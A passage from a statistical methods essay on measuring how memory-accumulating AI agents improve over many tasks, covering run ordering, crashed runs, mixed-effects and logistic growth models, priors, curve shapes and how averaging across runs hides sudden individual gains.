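Each block appears once in every column, so the average over the four runs covers all the tasks at every stage, and differences in difficulty between blocks cancel. Each block also comes directly after every other block once, which balances the influence of the work just before it. The design can't balance whole histories, since it uses only 4 of the 24 possible orders. With one run per order, the researcher also can't separate the effect of an order from random variation between runs. A second run in each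 order would make that possible.

A matched memory-free control accounts for changes that reordering the tasks cannot cancel. If a website slows down halfway through a month-long study, or the company that serves the model alters it, every run's score may fall at the same checkpoint. Testing the memory-free agent on the same items on the same day shows how much of the fall is unrelated to memory. Lin and colleagues compare the learning agent with one that goes through the same tasks without storing anything, which gives the total effect of learning. They also retest the learning agent with its memory switched off, which shows whether its advantage depends on what it stored.

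Branching takes less computation than starting every run from scratch. In one experiment in *EASE*, an agent completed 64 tasks, and then copies of its memory continued through the same 70 remaining tasks under different rules. With the model Qwen3-8B, the copy that kept editing its skills scored 58.0 percent, and one with frozen skills scored 52.1 percent. Because the copies share a past, nothing that happened in the first 64 tasks can explain the difference, which makes this a strong test of continued learning.

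Branches from one snapshot show only how runs diverge after that snapshot. Six branches all inherit the same early accidents, such as a haversine rule stored on the tenth task, so the spread between them omits variation that six independent runs would include. They also show the benefit of further learning for only one memory. The solution is to branch from several independent runs and count those original runs as the units. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow this principle in *EviCraft* with Minecraft agents, although they don't study accumulated memory. They run each agent five times from the same snapshot in each of ten worlds, average the repeats within each world, and base their intervals on the ten worlds instead of the 50 runs.

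### Runs that crash or stop early

Suppose six runs score 42, 40, 38, 36, 31 and 29 percent after 160 tasks, an average of 36. In the two weakest runs, the agent has stored so much clutter in memory that it exceeds its time limit and never reaches 320 tasks. The other four runs have the same scores at 320 tasks as at 160. Their average is 39, so a plot of the average score at each checkpoint shows a gain of three points, although no run improved.

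Dropping a run loses only precision if the run stopped for a reason unrelated to the agent's ability or growth, such as a power cut. Most interruptions are not so unrelated. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks, attributes 79 percent of unresolved attempts to timeouts, 19 percent to agents that stopped too soon, and only 3 percent to errors in the testing software. Timeouts and premature stops are part of how the agent performs, so they belong in its score. Researchers should still grade whatever a timed-out agent left behind, because some of that work passes. In an analysis of the related Terminal-Bench, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 11.8 percent of graded timeouts passed.

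The same analysis leaves out infrastructure failures, such as crashed servers and failed logins, which made up roughly 27 percent of all attempts. Even these failures can bias a curve if they become more common as a run goes on. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models used up their free daily quotas after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their scores. Growing memory could have a similar effect, because an agent that reads more notes uses more tokens per task and reaches its quota sooner. If every run has the same token budget, the later checkpoints contain mostly runs that used few tokens.

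A run that stops because of a server fault can resume from its last saved memory. If it cannot resume, the researcher should keep its earlier scores, which a mixed-effects model can still use. If the chance of stopping depends only on scores already recorded, a correctly specified model removes the bias caused by the missing scores. The model cannot remove that bias if an agent's ability collapses between checkpoints and this causes the crash, because the recorded scores do not show the collapse. Researchers should therefore report how many runs contribute to each point on the curve and why each missing run stopped.

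Some researchers count every missing result as a failure. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, does this for crashed attempts and calls the choice conservative. That is true when a developer wants to show that an agent is capable, but not when the developer claims inability, because each crash counted as a failure makes the agent look less dangerous. A safer approach is to calculate the score twice, counting all missing results first as failures and then as successes. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a software benchmark for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70 percent of those 477, its score on all 500 would be between 66.8 and 71.4 percent. A developer who claims inability should use the upper figure.

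## Mixed-effects models of growth

The simplest analysis of the six invented runs fits a separate straight line to each. Let x count the doublings of experience since the first checkpoint, so that x is 0 at 10 tasks, 1 at 20 tasks and 5 at 320 tasks. For run r,

score = aᵣ + cᵣx + error

where aᵣ is the run's level at 10 tasks and cᵣ is its gain per doubling. Every run has the same six checkpoints, so the average of the six lines is the line through the six mean scores, 22.2 + 3.37x. This line is about 2 points too high at both ends and 2 points too low at 40 tasks, because growth slows down and a line cannot bend. It is still good enough for building up the method.

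Fitting a separate line to each run gives noisy slopes. With 100 items per checkpoint, random variation in the answers alone gives each slope a standard error of about 1.1 points per doubling. Six separate lines also don't by themselves predict the slope of a seventh run, such as the next customer's.

### Letting runs vary around an average

A mixed-effects regression treats the six runs as a sample from all the runs the agent could have had:

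score = (b₀ + u₀ᵣ) + (b₁ + u₁ᵣ)x + error

The fixed effects b₀ and b₁ are the average level at 10 tasks and the average gain per doubling. The random effects u₀ᵣ and u₁ᵣ are run r's departures from those averages, and the regression assumes they follow normal distributions centred on zero. If the model includes only u₀ᵣ, a random intercept, the runs' lines are parallel. Adding u₁ᵣ, a random slope, lets the slopes differ between runs.

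Suppose b₁ is 3.37 points per doubling and the run slopes have a standard deviation of 1 point. A run two standard deviations above the average gains about 5.4 points per doubling, or 27 points over the whole study. The average run gains 17, and a run two standard deviations below it gains 7. A developer who makes an inability claim has to consider the run that gains 27 points, and a precise estimate of b₁ doesn't describe that run.

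Random slopes matter more for agents than for most human subjects. Runs of the same agent all start with the same empty memory, whereas children already differ when a study begins. The runs have completed only ten tasks by the first checkpoint, so lasting differences between them must mostly develop later. A regression with only random intercepts would miss these differences in growth because it gives every run the same slope.

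*Random-Effects Models for Longitudinal Data* (Laird and Ware, 1982) puts such regressions into one general form, drawing on earlier work on growth curves and variance estimation. In one of its air pollution examples, researchers measured how much air about 200 schoolchildren could breathe out in one second, first under normal conditions, then during a pollution alert and on three occasions after it. Laird and Ware started with a random intercept for each child. The measurements varied more from the alert onwards than at baseline, which suggested that some children were more sensitive than others, so they added a second random effect for each child's average change. They used its estimates to pick out 20 children for further study, many of whom turned out to have caught a cold. A researcher could likewise rank agent runs on u₁ᵣ and read the memories of the most extreme ones.

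The Laird–Ware form doesn't require every subject to be measured the same number of times or at the same times, so a run that missed two checkpoints can stay in the analysis. It also covers other kinds of grouping, such as patients clustered in hospitals, an example from Cnaan, Laird and Slasor's (1997) tutorial for medical statisticians, *Using the general linear mixed model to analyse unbalanced repeated measures*. The software guide *Mixed Models* explains that lme and lmer, the standard R functions for linear mixed models, still use this form.

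### Pass-or-fail items

A straight line through percentages works badly near zero, where scores on dangerous tasks often lie. It can predict a negative score. It also treats every checkpoint as equally noisy, although luck gives a 100-item score a standard error of 5 points at 50 percent and only 1.4 at 2 percent. A logistic mixed model avoids both problems by working with the individual answers:

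logit P(pass) = (b₀ + u₀ᵣ) + (b₁ + u₁ᵣ)x + vᵢ

- P(pass) is the probability that run r solves item i after x doublings of experience.
- The logit of P is ln[P/(1 − P)], the logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at 50 percent, −1.39 at 20 percent and −0.53 at 37 percent.
- b₀ is the log-odds of passing at 10 tasks, for an average run on an average item, and b₁ is the change in those log-odds with each doubling.
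- u₀ᵣ and u₁ᵣ are run r's departures in level and in growth. They may be correlated, for example if runs that start well also grow faster.
- vᵢ is the easiness of item i. It is positive for easy items, negative for hard ones and the same in every run.

The invented agent's mean score rose from 20 to 37 percent, a gain of 0.85 on the logit scale, or about 0.17 per doubling. Each doubling multiplies the odds of passing by about 1.19. This raises a score of 20 percent to 22.9 and a score of 50 percent to 54.3, so the same slope produces a larger gain in percentage points near the middle of the scale. Using all six checkpoints instead of the two end points lowers the slope to about 0.16.

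The crossed effect vᵢ accounts for the tendency of all six runs to fail the same hard items. If memory helps with some items and not others, the researcher can also give each item its own slope. Without those slopes, the standard error of b₁ will be too small for a claim about new items.

Researchers have to decide which effects to treat as random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items and prompt wordings as random because the conclusions should extend to others the researcher could have sampled, and treats the language models under comparison as fixed because the researcher chose them deliberately. By the same reasoning, a growth study would treat runs and items as random and two competing memory systems as fixed.

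### The average run is not the average of the runs

Suppose an agent's average run passes 5 percent of dangerous tasks, and run levels have a standard deviation of 1.2 on the logit scale. A run one standard deviation above the average passes 15 percent, 10 points more, while a run one below passes 1.6 percent, only about 3 points less. A run two standard deviations above passes 37 percent. High runs therefore raise the mean more than low runs reduce it, and the mean over all runs is 8.3 percent.

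In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write themselves a "playbook" of lessons. In one setting, where the agent writes code to operate nine apps, three runs of the same procedure scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 percent, compared with 78.4 percent without a playbook. The three scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 on the logit scale, although the runs differed only in task order and the random sampling of the language model's output. Luck during testing explains little of this variation, since retesting a playbook never changed its score by more than 5 points.

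Differences between items have the same effect. The slope of 0.17 came from scores averaged over 100 items, so it is a population-average slope and not b₁ itself. A common approximation links the two:

population-average slope ≈ b₁ / √(1 + 0.35σ²)

where σ² is the total variance of the random effects on the logit scale. If items have a standard deviation of 2, which roughly matches the 30-point spread in success rates assumed earlier, b₁ has to be about 0.26 to produce a population-average slope of 0.17. The fitted curve for an average item would start at about 11 percent, even though the agent's mean score at that point is 20. A developer who converts b₀ + b₁x straight back into a percentage will therefore understate the expected score of this agent. The correct calculation averages the pass probability over the random effects.

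### Partial pooling

A mixed-effects regression doesn't take any run's own line at face value. Its estimate for a run lies between that run's line and the average line, and statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage. If τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes and s is the standard error of one run's fitted slope, the run's own slope gets a weight of approximately

τ² / (τ² + s²)

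With τ = 1 and s = 1.1, the weight on a run's own slope is 0.45. A run whose own slope is 5.4 points per doubling therefore gets an estimate of 3.37 + 0.45 × 2.03, or about 4.3. With 400 items per checkpoint, s would halve, the weight would rise to 0.77, and the estimate would be 4.9. If the run crashed after its third checkpoint, s would be about 3 points and the weight would be about 0.1.

Shrinkage usually makes the estimates more accurate overall, because extreme slopes in short, noisy records are largely due to chance. But it can weaken a claim that an agent is unable to do something, since it also lowers the estimated slope of a run that really is growing unusually fast. Shrinkage also depends on the assumption that slopes are normally distributed. Pham and colleagues found that the same procedure could write either a helpful or a harmful playbook in three of the six settings that produced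 any harmful run. If an agent's runs fall into two such clusters, the regression will pull the estimates for both towards a middle where few runs lie. Reporting each run's own slope next to its pooled estimate would let readers see when this is happening.

### Errors that last from one checkpoint to the next

The regression described so far assumes that once a run's intercept and slope are known, its remaining errors are independent. That is doubtful for an agent that accumulates memory, because a bad stored rule can lower scores at several checkpoints in a row before the agent deletes it.

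Laird and Ware's general form allows errors within a subject to be correlated, and Heagerty's lecture notes, *Linear Mixed Models*, present combining random effects with serial correlation as standard. In the most common version, errors one checkpoint apart have a correlation φ, errors two apart φ², and so on. With φ = 0.6, the correlation between the first and last of six checkpoints is below 0.1. A logistic regression has no separate error term on the logit scale, so the researcher adds an effect for each run at each checkpoint and lets neighbouring effects correlate.

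A run may also drift, keeping each chance gain or loss and adding new ones. Stirrup's *covBM* software adds this kind of drift, called Brownian motion, to mixed-effects regressions. It grew out of work on immune-cell counts in patients with HIV. Stirrup points out that random slopes alone make strong assumptions about how repeated measurements depend on one another.

If each doubling adds a random step with a standard deviation of 3 points, the runs' gains after five doublings will have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. Fixed slopes that vary across runs with a standard deviation of 1.34 points per doubling would produce the same spread. After ten doublings, the random steps give a standard deviation of 9.5 points and the fixed slopes give 13.4. It is hard to distinguish these explanations with six runs of six checkpoints each, so any forecast rests on an assumption about which is right.

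The average slope is safer because, when every run has the same checkpoints, a researcher can reduce each run to one slope and calculate the standard error from the variation among those slopes. Each run then contributes a single number, so correlation within a run doesn't distort the standard error.

### What three to six runs can show

Suppose the true slopes in the invented study have a standard deviation of 1 point, and test noise adds error with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The fitted slopes will then have a standard deviation of about 1.5, and the average of six will have a standard error of 0.61. The usual 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, is 2.2 to 4.6 points per doubling.

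That interval is too narrow because it assumes the variation between runs is known, when the researcher estimated it from six numbers. Laird and Ware wrote in 1982 that no correction for this was available. Two corrections are now standard. Satterthwaite's method replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, and the Kenward–Roger method also adjusts the standard error. For six complete runs, the appropriate multiplier is 2.57 and the interval becomes 1.8 to 4.9. With three runs and the same spread, the multiplier is 4.30 and the interval becomes −0.3 to 7.1, so the study could not show that the agent improves. Both corrections were designed for linear regressions with normal errors. For a logistic regression, a researcher can instead simulate many studies from the fitted equation and see how much the estimates vary.

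Six runs provide much less information about how much slopes differ between runs than about the average slope. If the fitted slopes have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation extends from zero to about 3.5 points per doubling. At the upper end, a run two standard deviations above the average would gain more than 10 points per doubling instead of 5.4.

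The estimated standard deviation of the slopes will often be exactly zero. When the true value is 1, in about a quarter of studies with six runs and about 42 percent of studies with three, the fitted slopes will vary less than test noise alone would predict. Software then reports no variation in growth, and many researchers respond by dropping the random slope. This makes the interval for b₁ too narrow in the studies where the runs looked alike by chance.

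Maximum likelihood underestimates variances because it doesn't account for the information used to estimate the averages. In this example, where the true slope variance is 1, its estimates would average about 0.63 with six runs and 0.26 with three, before any negative estimates are set to zero. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects this bias in linear regressions, and Laird and Ware generally preferred it. The usual R function for logistic mixed models, glmer, uses ordinary maximum likelihood.

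### Choosing a prior

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data come in. This avoids variance estimates of exactly zero and carries uncertainty about the variances into every other result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a non-Bayesian software package but acknowledges that Bayesian inference is more principled for small samples. *Statistical points and pitfalls* (Boscardin, Sebok-Syer and Pusic, 2022), a guide for medical educators, also mentions it as a way to ease small-sample problems.

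With six runs, however, the prior can determine the result. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses half-normal priors for standard deviations, which allow only positive values and favour small ones. In several of its examples the prior has a scale of 0.1 logits, which puts 95 percent of the probability below 0.2. Some of those examples have thousands of answers per group, so the data can largely override the prior, but six runs couldn't do that as easily. If the spread that Pham and colleagues found had developed over five doublings, the run slopes would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 per doubling, and under this prior the probability of a value at least that high is less than 2 percent.

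Past studies are only a rough guide to a better scale. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 from the language model's random sampling in household tasks, or about 2.1 combined. The three playbook runs had a standard deviation of 26 points, which a prior based on the household tasks would nearly rule out. For an inability claim, the prior should allow large differences between runs, and the developer should repeat the analysis with wider and narrower priors. If the claim holds only under the narrower ones, the study needs more runs.

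### Other methods for repeated measures

Repeated-measures analysis of variance tests whether mean scores differ between checkpoints. It treats the checkpoints as separate categories, so it doesn't assume that scores follow a straight line. The classic version needs complete data from every run. It also assumes sphericity, meaning that the difference in scores between two checkpoints has the same variance across runs for every pair of checkpoints. Diverging runs violate this assumption. With six checkpoints, for example, slopes with a standard deviation of 1 per checkpoint add 1 to the variance of the difference between neighbouring checkpoints, and 25 to the variance of the difference between the first and the last. With standard corrections, the method suffices when all runs finish and the only question is whether the average changed.

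Generalised estimating equations estimate the population-average curve directly. The researcher guesses how scores within a run correlate, and the standard errors remain valid even if the guess is wrong, provided there are many runs. A few dozen is a common minimum. The ordinary version also needs missing scores to be unrelated to ability, a stricter condition than a mixed-effects regression requires. With fifty complete runs, the method would estimate the average score across customers well, but it does not estimate the distribution of individual runs. *Linear mixed models*, an online textbook chapter, gives this limitation as the reason for moving to mixed-effects regressions. Without that distribution, the method cannot show how fast an unusually capable run might grow.

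Latent growth models come from structural equation modelling and treat each run's level and slope as hidden variables, which can't be observed directly. For straight-line growth at shared checkpoints, their equations are the same as those of a linear mixed-effects regression. They have an advantage over that regression when several tests measure one underlying ability, or when the researcher wants to use growth to predict something else, such as later accidents. Boscardin and colleagues say that growth modelling needs at least three time points and cite a common recommendation of about 100 subjects. Few laboratories will pay for 100 long runs, so for now latent growth models suit large collections of customer records better than experiments.

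For a handful of complete runs, a t-test on the slopes is often enough. It gives nearly the same answer about average growth as a linear mixed-effects regression, and readers can check it by hand. The regression is worth using when runs have missing checkpoints, when items differ in difficulty, or when the goal is to predict how a new run might behave.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

AI researchers mostly use these regressions, often called hierarchical or multilevel models, to compare systems that do not change. Luettgau and colleagues fit them to scores from coding, reasoning and agent benchmarks. In the agent example, four language models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA about ten times each at various levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks the models either always passed or always failed, so the researchers gave each task its own success rate. A growth study will probably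 find the same pattern, and items that all runs pass, or all runs fail, at every checkpoint contribute almost nothing to the estimate of growth. Luettgau and colleagues note that their framework, HiBayES, could in principle compare evaluations separated in time, but their worked examples compare language models, subject areas and reasoning effort.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fit a Bayesian logistic regression to roughly 30,000 attempts at agent tasks, with crossed effects for tasks, language models and scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). Most of the nine main benchmarks cover only two or three scaffolds, so even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the models' ranking by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A growth study with only three runs is limited in the same way. Hardy and colleagues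 also warn that priors will produce estimates for comparisons the data barely support, but won't supply the missing evidence.

Two other recent studies use simpler mixed-effects models, without slopes, to measure how much repeated attempts differ. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, fits linear mixed models by REML and finds more variation between trials of the same scenario than between scenarios on all nine of its measures. *Business Arena* (2026) runs each language model ten times in a simulated marketplace. Differences between runs of the same language model account for 35.2 percent of the variation in final net worth. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) instead uses analysis of variance, but acknowledges that a mixed-effects model with random task effects would have been more appropriate.

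The closest published match to the equation in this section models change within a single working session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told the coding agent Claude Code to begin every function it wrote with a particular comment. The main analysis fits a logistic regression with random intercepts for session and task to 11,637 functions from 1,150 sessions. The slope is −0.0578 per function, so the odds that the agent follows the instruction fall by 5.6 percent with each function it writes. McMillan found this trend while exploring the data and reports that the decline is uneven.

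The regression has no random slopes, even though the slopes varied widely across the three tasks that needed many functions (+0.005, −0.046 and −0.185). If we treat these tasks as a sample of coding work in general, their mean slope of −0.075 has a standard error of about 0.057, roughly fifteen times the published 0.0039. Three tasks are then too few to establish that compliance generally declines, although it fell steeply in one task and showed no clear trend in another.

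A non-exhaustive literature search found no studies that fit mixed-effects growth models to agents accumulating memory. The nearest work fits one curve at a time. *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026) compares two memory designs with a memory-free control over 14 batches of characters. A line fitted to the batch differences rises by 1.08 points per batch for one design (p = 0.040) and falls by 0.31 for the other (p = 0.502). The paper labels this analysis exploratory. Its counts imply that each design went through the 668 items only once, so the p-values cannot account for variation between runs.

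*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reports data much better suited to a growth model. The researchers froze each agent's stored tools, strategies and notes at successive checkpoints and tested them in held-out games. In chess, an agent played 12 such games at each of 21 checkpoints. If every game is a win or a loss, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 14 points, so pooling across checkpoints and runs would help a great deal. The researchers instead fit a separate curve for each language model and environment, and calculate intervals by simulating new results from the fitted curve. Those intervals reflect luck in the games but not differences between runs. This could be a serious omission, because a single mistake can change a run abruptly. In the board game Go, Claude Opus 5 had improved substantially before an error in one of its self-made tools sharply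 lowered its score at the final checkpoint. A random effect for runs could capture how often such abrupt changes happen, but only if the researchers repeated the whole learning process several times for each language model.

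## Shapes of growth curve, and what averaging hides

The straight line 22.2 + 3.37x misses some of the invented averages by about 2 points. That hardly matters between 10 and 320 tasks, but the choice of curve matters a great deal at 10,000 tasks, because curves that nearly coincide over the tested range can diverge widely beyond it. The table lists eight common forms and their predicted scores at 10,000 tasks after a least-squares fit to the six averages (20, 26, 31, 34, 36 and 37 percent). In the formulas, k is the number of tasks completed, x is the number of doublings since 10 tasks, and the other letters are fitted constants.

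| Form | Score | Beyond the tested range | At 10,000 tasks (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bk | Every task adds the same amount | 447 |
| Logarithmic | a + bx | Every doubling adds the same amount | 56 |
| Power law | A·kᵇ | Every doubling multiplies the score by the same factor | 66 |
| Power law with a ceiling | C − A·k⁻ᵇ | The score approaches C very slowly | 40 |
| Saturating exponential | C − A·e^(−k/κ) | The score soon comes very close to C | 36 |
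| Logistic | C / (1 + e^(−s(x − m))) | After a slow start and a steep middle, the score approaches C | 38 |
| Piecewise | a + bx, with a new slope after a bend | The last slope continues | 45 |
| Rise and decline | a + bx − cx² | The score peaks, then falls faster and faster | 21 |

The linear form fails over long stretches because it predicts an impossible score of 447 percent. The logarithmic curve also passes 100 percent eventually, but only after about 88 million tasks, so its lack of a ceiling doesn't matter in practice. Power laws have a problem at the start, because k⁻ᵇ is infinite when the memory is empty. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* gives a similar example, a power function that produces a probability of 1.072, and fixes it by adding 1 to the time variable.

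The exponential and the power law both rise steadily towards a ceiling, but they close the remaining gap at different rates. The fitted exponential halves the gap every 19 tasks. The fitted power law halves it each time total experience grows 3.4-fold, so it keeps rising long after the exponential has levelled off. The logistic form here has doublings of experience on its horizontal axis, as does the "log-sigmoid" that EdgeBench fits to its 12-hour runs.

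### What could produce each shape

One simple mechanism, reusable skills running out, can produce several of these curves. Suppose an agent stores a working procedure the first time it meets each kind of task, and always succeeds at that kind afterwards. Its score is then the share of future tasks that belong to kinds it has already met. How that share grows depends on how common the different kinds are:

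- If N kinds are equally common, the share the agent has not met after k tasks is about e^(−k/N), which gives a saturating exponential.
- If the r-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/r², the unmet share shrinks roughly as 1/√k, which gives a power law with a ceiling.
- If the frequency is proportional to 1/r, each doubling of experience adds about the same amount until the agent has met most kinds, which gives a long logarithmic stretch.
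- If frequencies fall a little more slowly than 1/r, the share grows roughly as a power of k until the kinds run out.

This explanation is conjecture, because studies of agent memory rarely report how often each kind of task recurs. Growth would be linear only if every task taught the agent something new and equally useful, which could hold only early in a run. A logistic curve could arise if the agent needs a few basic procedures before it can learn the rest. Both explanations are also conjecture.

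Performance declines when the harm from added memory grows faster than the benefit. Retrieval may be one source of that harm. *Memento* (2025) notes that most memory systems keep adding cases without selecting among them, which leads to a "swamping problem" where the burden of searching outweighs the value of the extra cases. *TIDE* (2026) reports a related pattern within single household tasks. Agents that succeeded usually used a critical piece of information soon after finding it, while many that failed had let a long time pass. However, failed attempts often run longer, which by itself would leave room for longer delays.

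Wrong lessons are another candidate. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent solves without memory but fails with it. Linking each stored lesson to the log it came from lowered the rate of such failures from 6.5 to 4.5 percent. The same system scored 10.7 points higher on average than the agent without memory, so its memory helped on some tasks and hurt on others. A single overall rate can't show whether the harm grows with experience.

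The evidence on long histories is mixed. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a test of personal assistants, scores generally fell as the history grew from a week to a quarter. Longer histories contained more memories, more entries that later events had overturned, and more to keep track of, so the study can't separate the effects of crowding, staleness and a harder test. *MemGuard* (2026), by contrast, found that the advantage of memory on streams of web tasks widened at later checkpoints. The checkpoints show cumulative averages, so the widening means that the current gap is larger than the average gap so far. However, each curve follows one memory through one order of tasks.

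Deleting old entries could also shape the curve. *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026) mentions two systems, MemoryBank and SAGE, that prune obsolete entries on a schedule modelled on human forgetting. If an agent adds n useful entries per task and deletes a fraction d of its store per task, the store holds

(n/d) × (1 − e^(−dk))

useful entries after k tasks. The score could therefore level off although there is still plenty to learn. A fixed size limit would instead have no effect until the store filled up, and then the curve might bend sharply, as in the piecewise form. The agent that lost its rules about heat when its 20 slots filled with electrical ones shows that eviction can do damage, but no study has shown that it produces either of these curves.

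### Giving each run its own curve

In a linear mixed-effects model each run has its own level and slope. A nonlinear mixed-effects model extends this to curved forms. With a saturating exponential, for example, the score of run r is

score = Cᵣ − Aᵣ·e^(−k/κᵣ) + error

where each run has its own ceiling Cᵣ, its own distance to climb Aᵣ and its own time scale κᵣ. The model assumes that these constants vary around averages shared by all runs. It is called nonlinear because κᵣ sits inside the exponential, so a change in it doesn't simply add to the score.

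This flexibility requires estimating ten quantities from six runs: three averages, three standard deviations, three correlations and an error variance. The software starts from a guess and adjusts all ten until the likelihood, which measures how well they account for the data, stops improving. With few checkpoints, it often fails to converge, because a high ceiling with slow growth looks almost the same as a low ceiling with fast growth. Power-law curves with ceilings of 38 and 47 percent both pass within 1.1 points of all six invented averages, while a single run's score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points from chance alone. The likelihood is then nearly flat across a wide range of ceilings. The software may keep trying values in this range without converging, put one run's ceiling above 100 percent, or report that the runs don't differ at all.

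Better starting values sometimes help. Researchers can also let only the ceiling vary between runs, or use priors that keep the constants within plausible limits. Both restrictions add assumptions. For example, if every run has the same κ, the model cannot represent a run that grows slowly for a long time and ends up well above the others. Checkpoints beyond the bend in the curve add information about the ceiling, which a better algorithm cannot do.

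### Ten skills, each learned in one jump

A smooth curve doesn't show that anything inside the agent changed smoothly. Suppose a test has ten items for each of ten skills, and the agent fails every item for a skill until it stores the right procedure, then passes them all. In one run, it stores the ten procedures after 3, 8, 14, 22, 30, 40, 52, 69, 95 and 150 tasks.

| Tasks completed | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
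|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills learned | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Score (percent) | 20 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| 100 × (1 − e^(−k/50)) | 18 | 33 | 55 | 80 | 96 |

A saturating exponential fits the score to within 5 points at every checkpoint. Its time scale of 50 tasks describes how the ten discoveries are spaced, not how fast any skill improves. If the agent had made them after 10, 20, 40, 80 tasks and so on, the same ten jumps would have produced a logarithmic curve.

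Suppose a dangerous task requires all ten skills. After 80 tasks, the agent scores 80 percent on the test but cannot do the dangerous task at all. It remains unable to do it until it has completed 150 tasks, after which it can do it every time. A researcher who tracked only the dangerous task would see zeros at four checkpoints in a row and might reasonably, but wrongly, fit a flat line.

Averaging over runs distorts curves in a similar way. The textbook chapter *Combining information from multiple participants* simulates 100 learners who all improve at a nearly constant rate once they start. They start at different times, one almost immediately and another after 80 trials, so the average curve misleadingly suggests that learning begins immediately and speeds up and slows down gradually.

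Differences in speed have a further effect. If run r closes its gap to the ceiling as e^(−λk), and the rates λ follow an exponential distribution with mean λ₀, the average remaining gap is

1 / (1 + λ₀k)

which is a power law. With λ₀ = 0.02, a run with the average rate has closed all but 0.005 percent of its gap after 500 tasks, yet 9 percent of the average gap remains because of the slow runs. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) develops this mathematics for learning and forgetting and confirms that averaged exponentials tend towards a power function. Averaging preserves the shape only when the constants that differ between runs enter the formula additively, as a and b do in a + bx.

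### Evidence from people and animals

The review *Slow or sudden* traces psychologists' concern about averaging to the 1930s, when Krechevsky argued that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying individuals. Estes gave the standard mathematical warning in 1956. He showed that a mean curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves, and concluded that averaged data generally cannot reveal the form of individual learning, as *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts. For example, people learning to sort objects by a hidden rule may discover it suddenly but at different times, so the group curve rises gradually as more of them find it.

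The largest test of this idea concerns how practice speeds up a response, which psychologists for decades treated as a power law. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted power and exponential curves to 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. The exponential fitted better in every data set that kept individuals separate, and averaging biased the comparison towards the power law. In *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), Evans, Brown and colleagues questioned whether improvement slows steadily from the start, as both curves assume. An exponential that begins after a delay did better in most of the tasks they examined.

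A smaller study of surgical training, *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, found the same kind of mismatch. Participants tied a keyhole-surgery knot 69 times. Most individual curves fitted a single-phase exponential, but the group curves fitted a two-phase exponential, with a fast phase and a slow one. Someone who saw only the group curves might have looked for two learning processes in each trainee.

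In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam re-examined records from conditioning experiments, in which pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice learned that a signal predicted an event such as food. Individual animals often went from hardly responding to responding at nearly their full rate within a short stretch of trials. The researchers concluded that the familiar gradual learning curve in these experiments was an artefact of averaging.

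Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, tested this claim on 23 rats. Each rat received 20 signals a day for 18 days, each followed by a food pellet. The average response followed an exponential curve with an R² of 0.99. Harris then fitted a separate curve to each of 22 rats, using a form that could represent either a sudden step or a gradual rise. The rats took an average of 129 trials to go from 10 to 90 percent of their final response rate, with a range of 7 to 357. So a few rats did change abruptly, but most did not.

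Harris also found a flaw in the evidence for sudden jumps. An algorithm from Gallistel and colleagues finds the point of sharpest change in each animal's record. When Harris aligned the rats' records at those points, the average showed a clear step. But simulated rats that learned smoothly, with random variation added, showed almost the same step. The algorithm tends to pick points where chance produced a large difference between neighbouring trials, so averaging the aligned records produces a jump even when learning is smooth. Researchers who look for sudden improvement in agents should therefore run the same search on simulated smooth trajectories with realistic noise.

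### When the average is the right target

The average is still useful for predicting group totals. If a company wants to know how many support requests 10,000 agents will resolve next month, the answer is 10,000 times the mean per agent, whatever the shape of the individual trajectories. The same holds for total cost or the expected number of errors. For such claims, a power law may summarize the whole group well even if it describes no single run.

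The average across agents is the wrong basis for claims about individual agents. A mean success rate of 5 percent on a dangerous task could mean that every agent succeeds one time in twenty, or that one agent in twenty always succeeds. In the second case, 10,000 deployed agents would include 500 that succeed every time. The average is also the wrong basis for claims about when an ability will appear, because if runs change suddenly but at different times, their average changes gradually over the whole period.

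Sometimes a different kind of average preserves the shape of the individual curves. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* shows five curves that rise at the same rate but from different points. Averaging their heights gives a curve unlike any of them, but averaging them horizontally would keep their shape. For agents, this means calculating the mean number of tasks that runs need to reach each score. It works only if every run reaches that score, so the researcher must also report how many never did.

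### Choosing between curves

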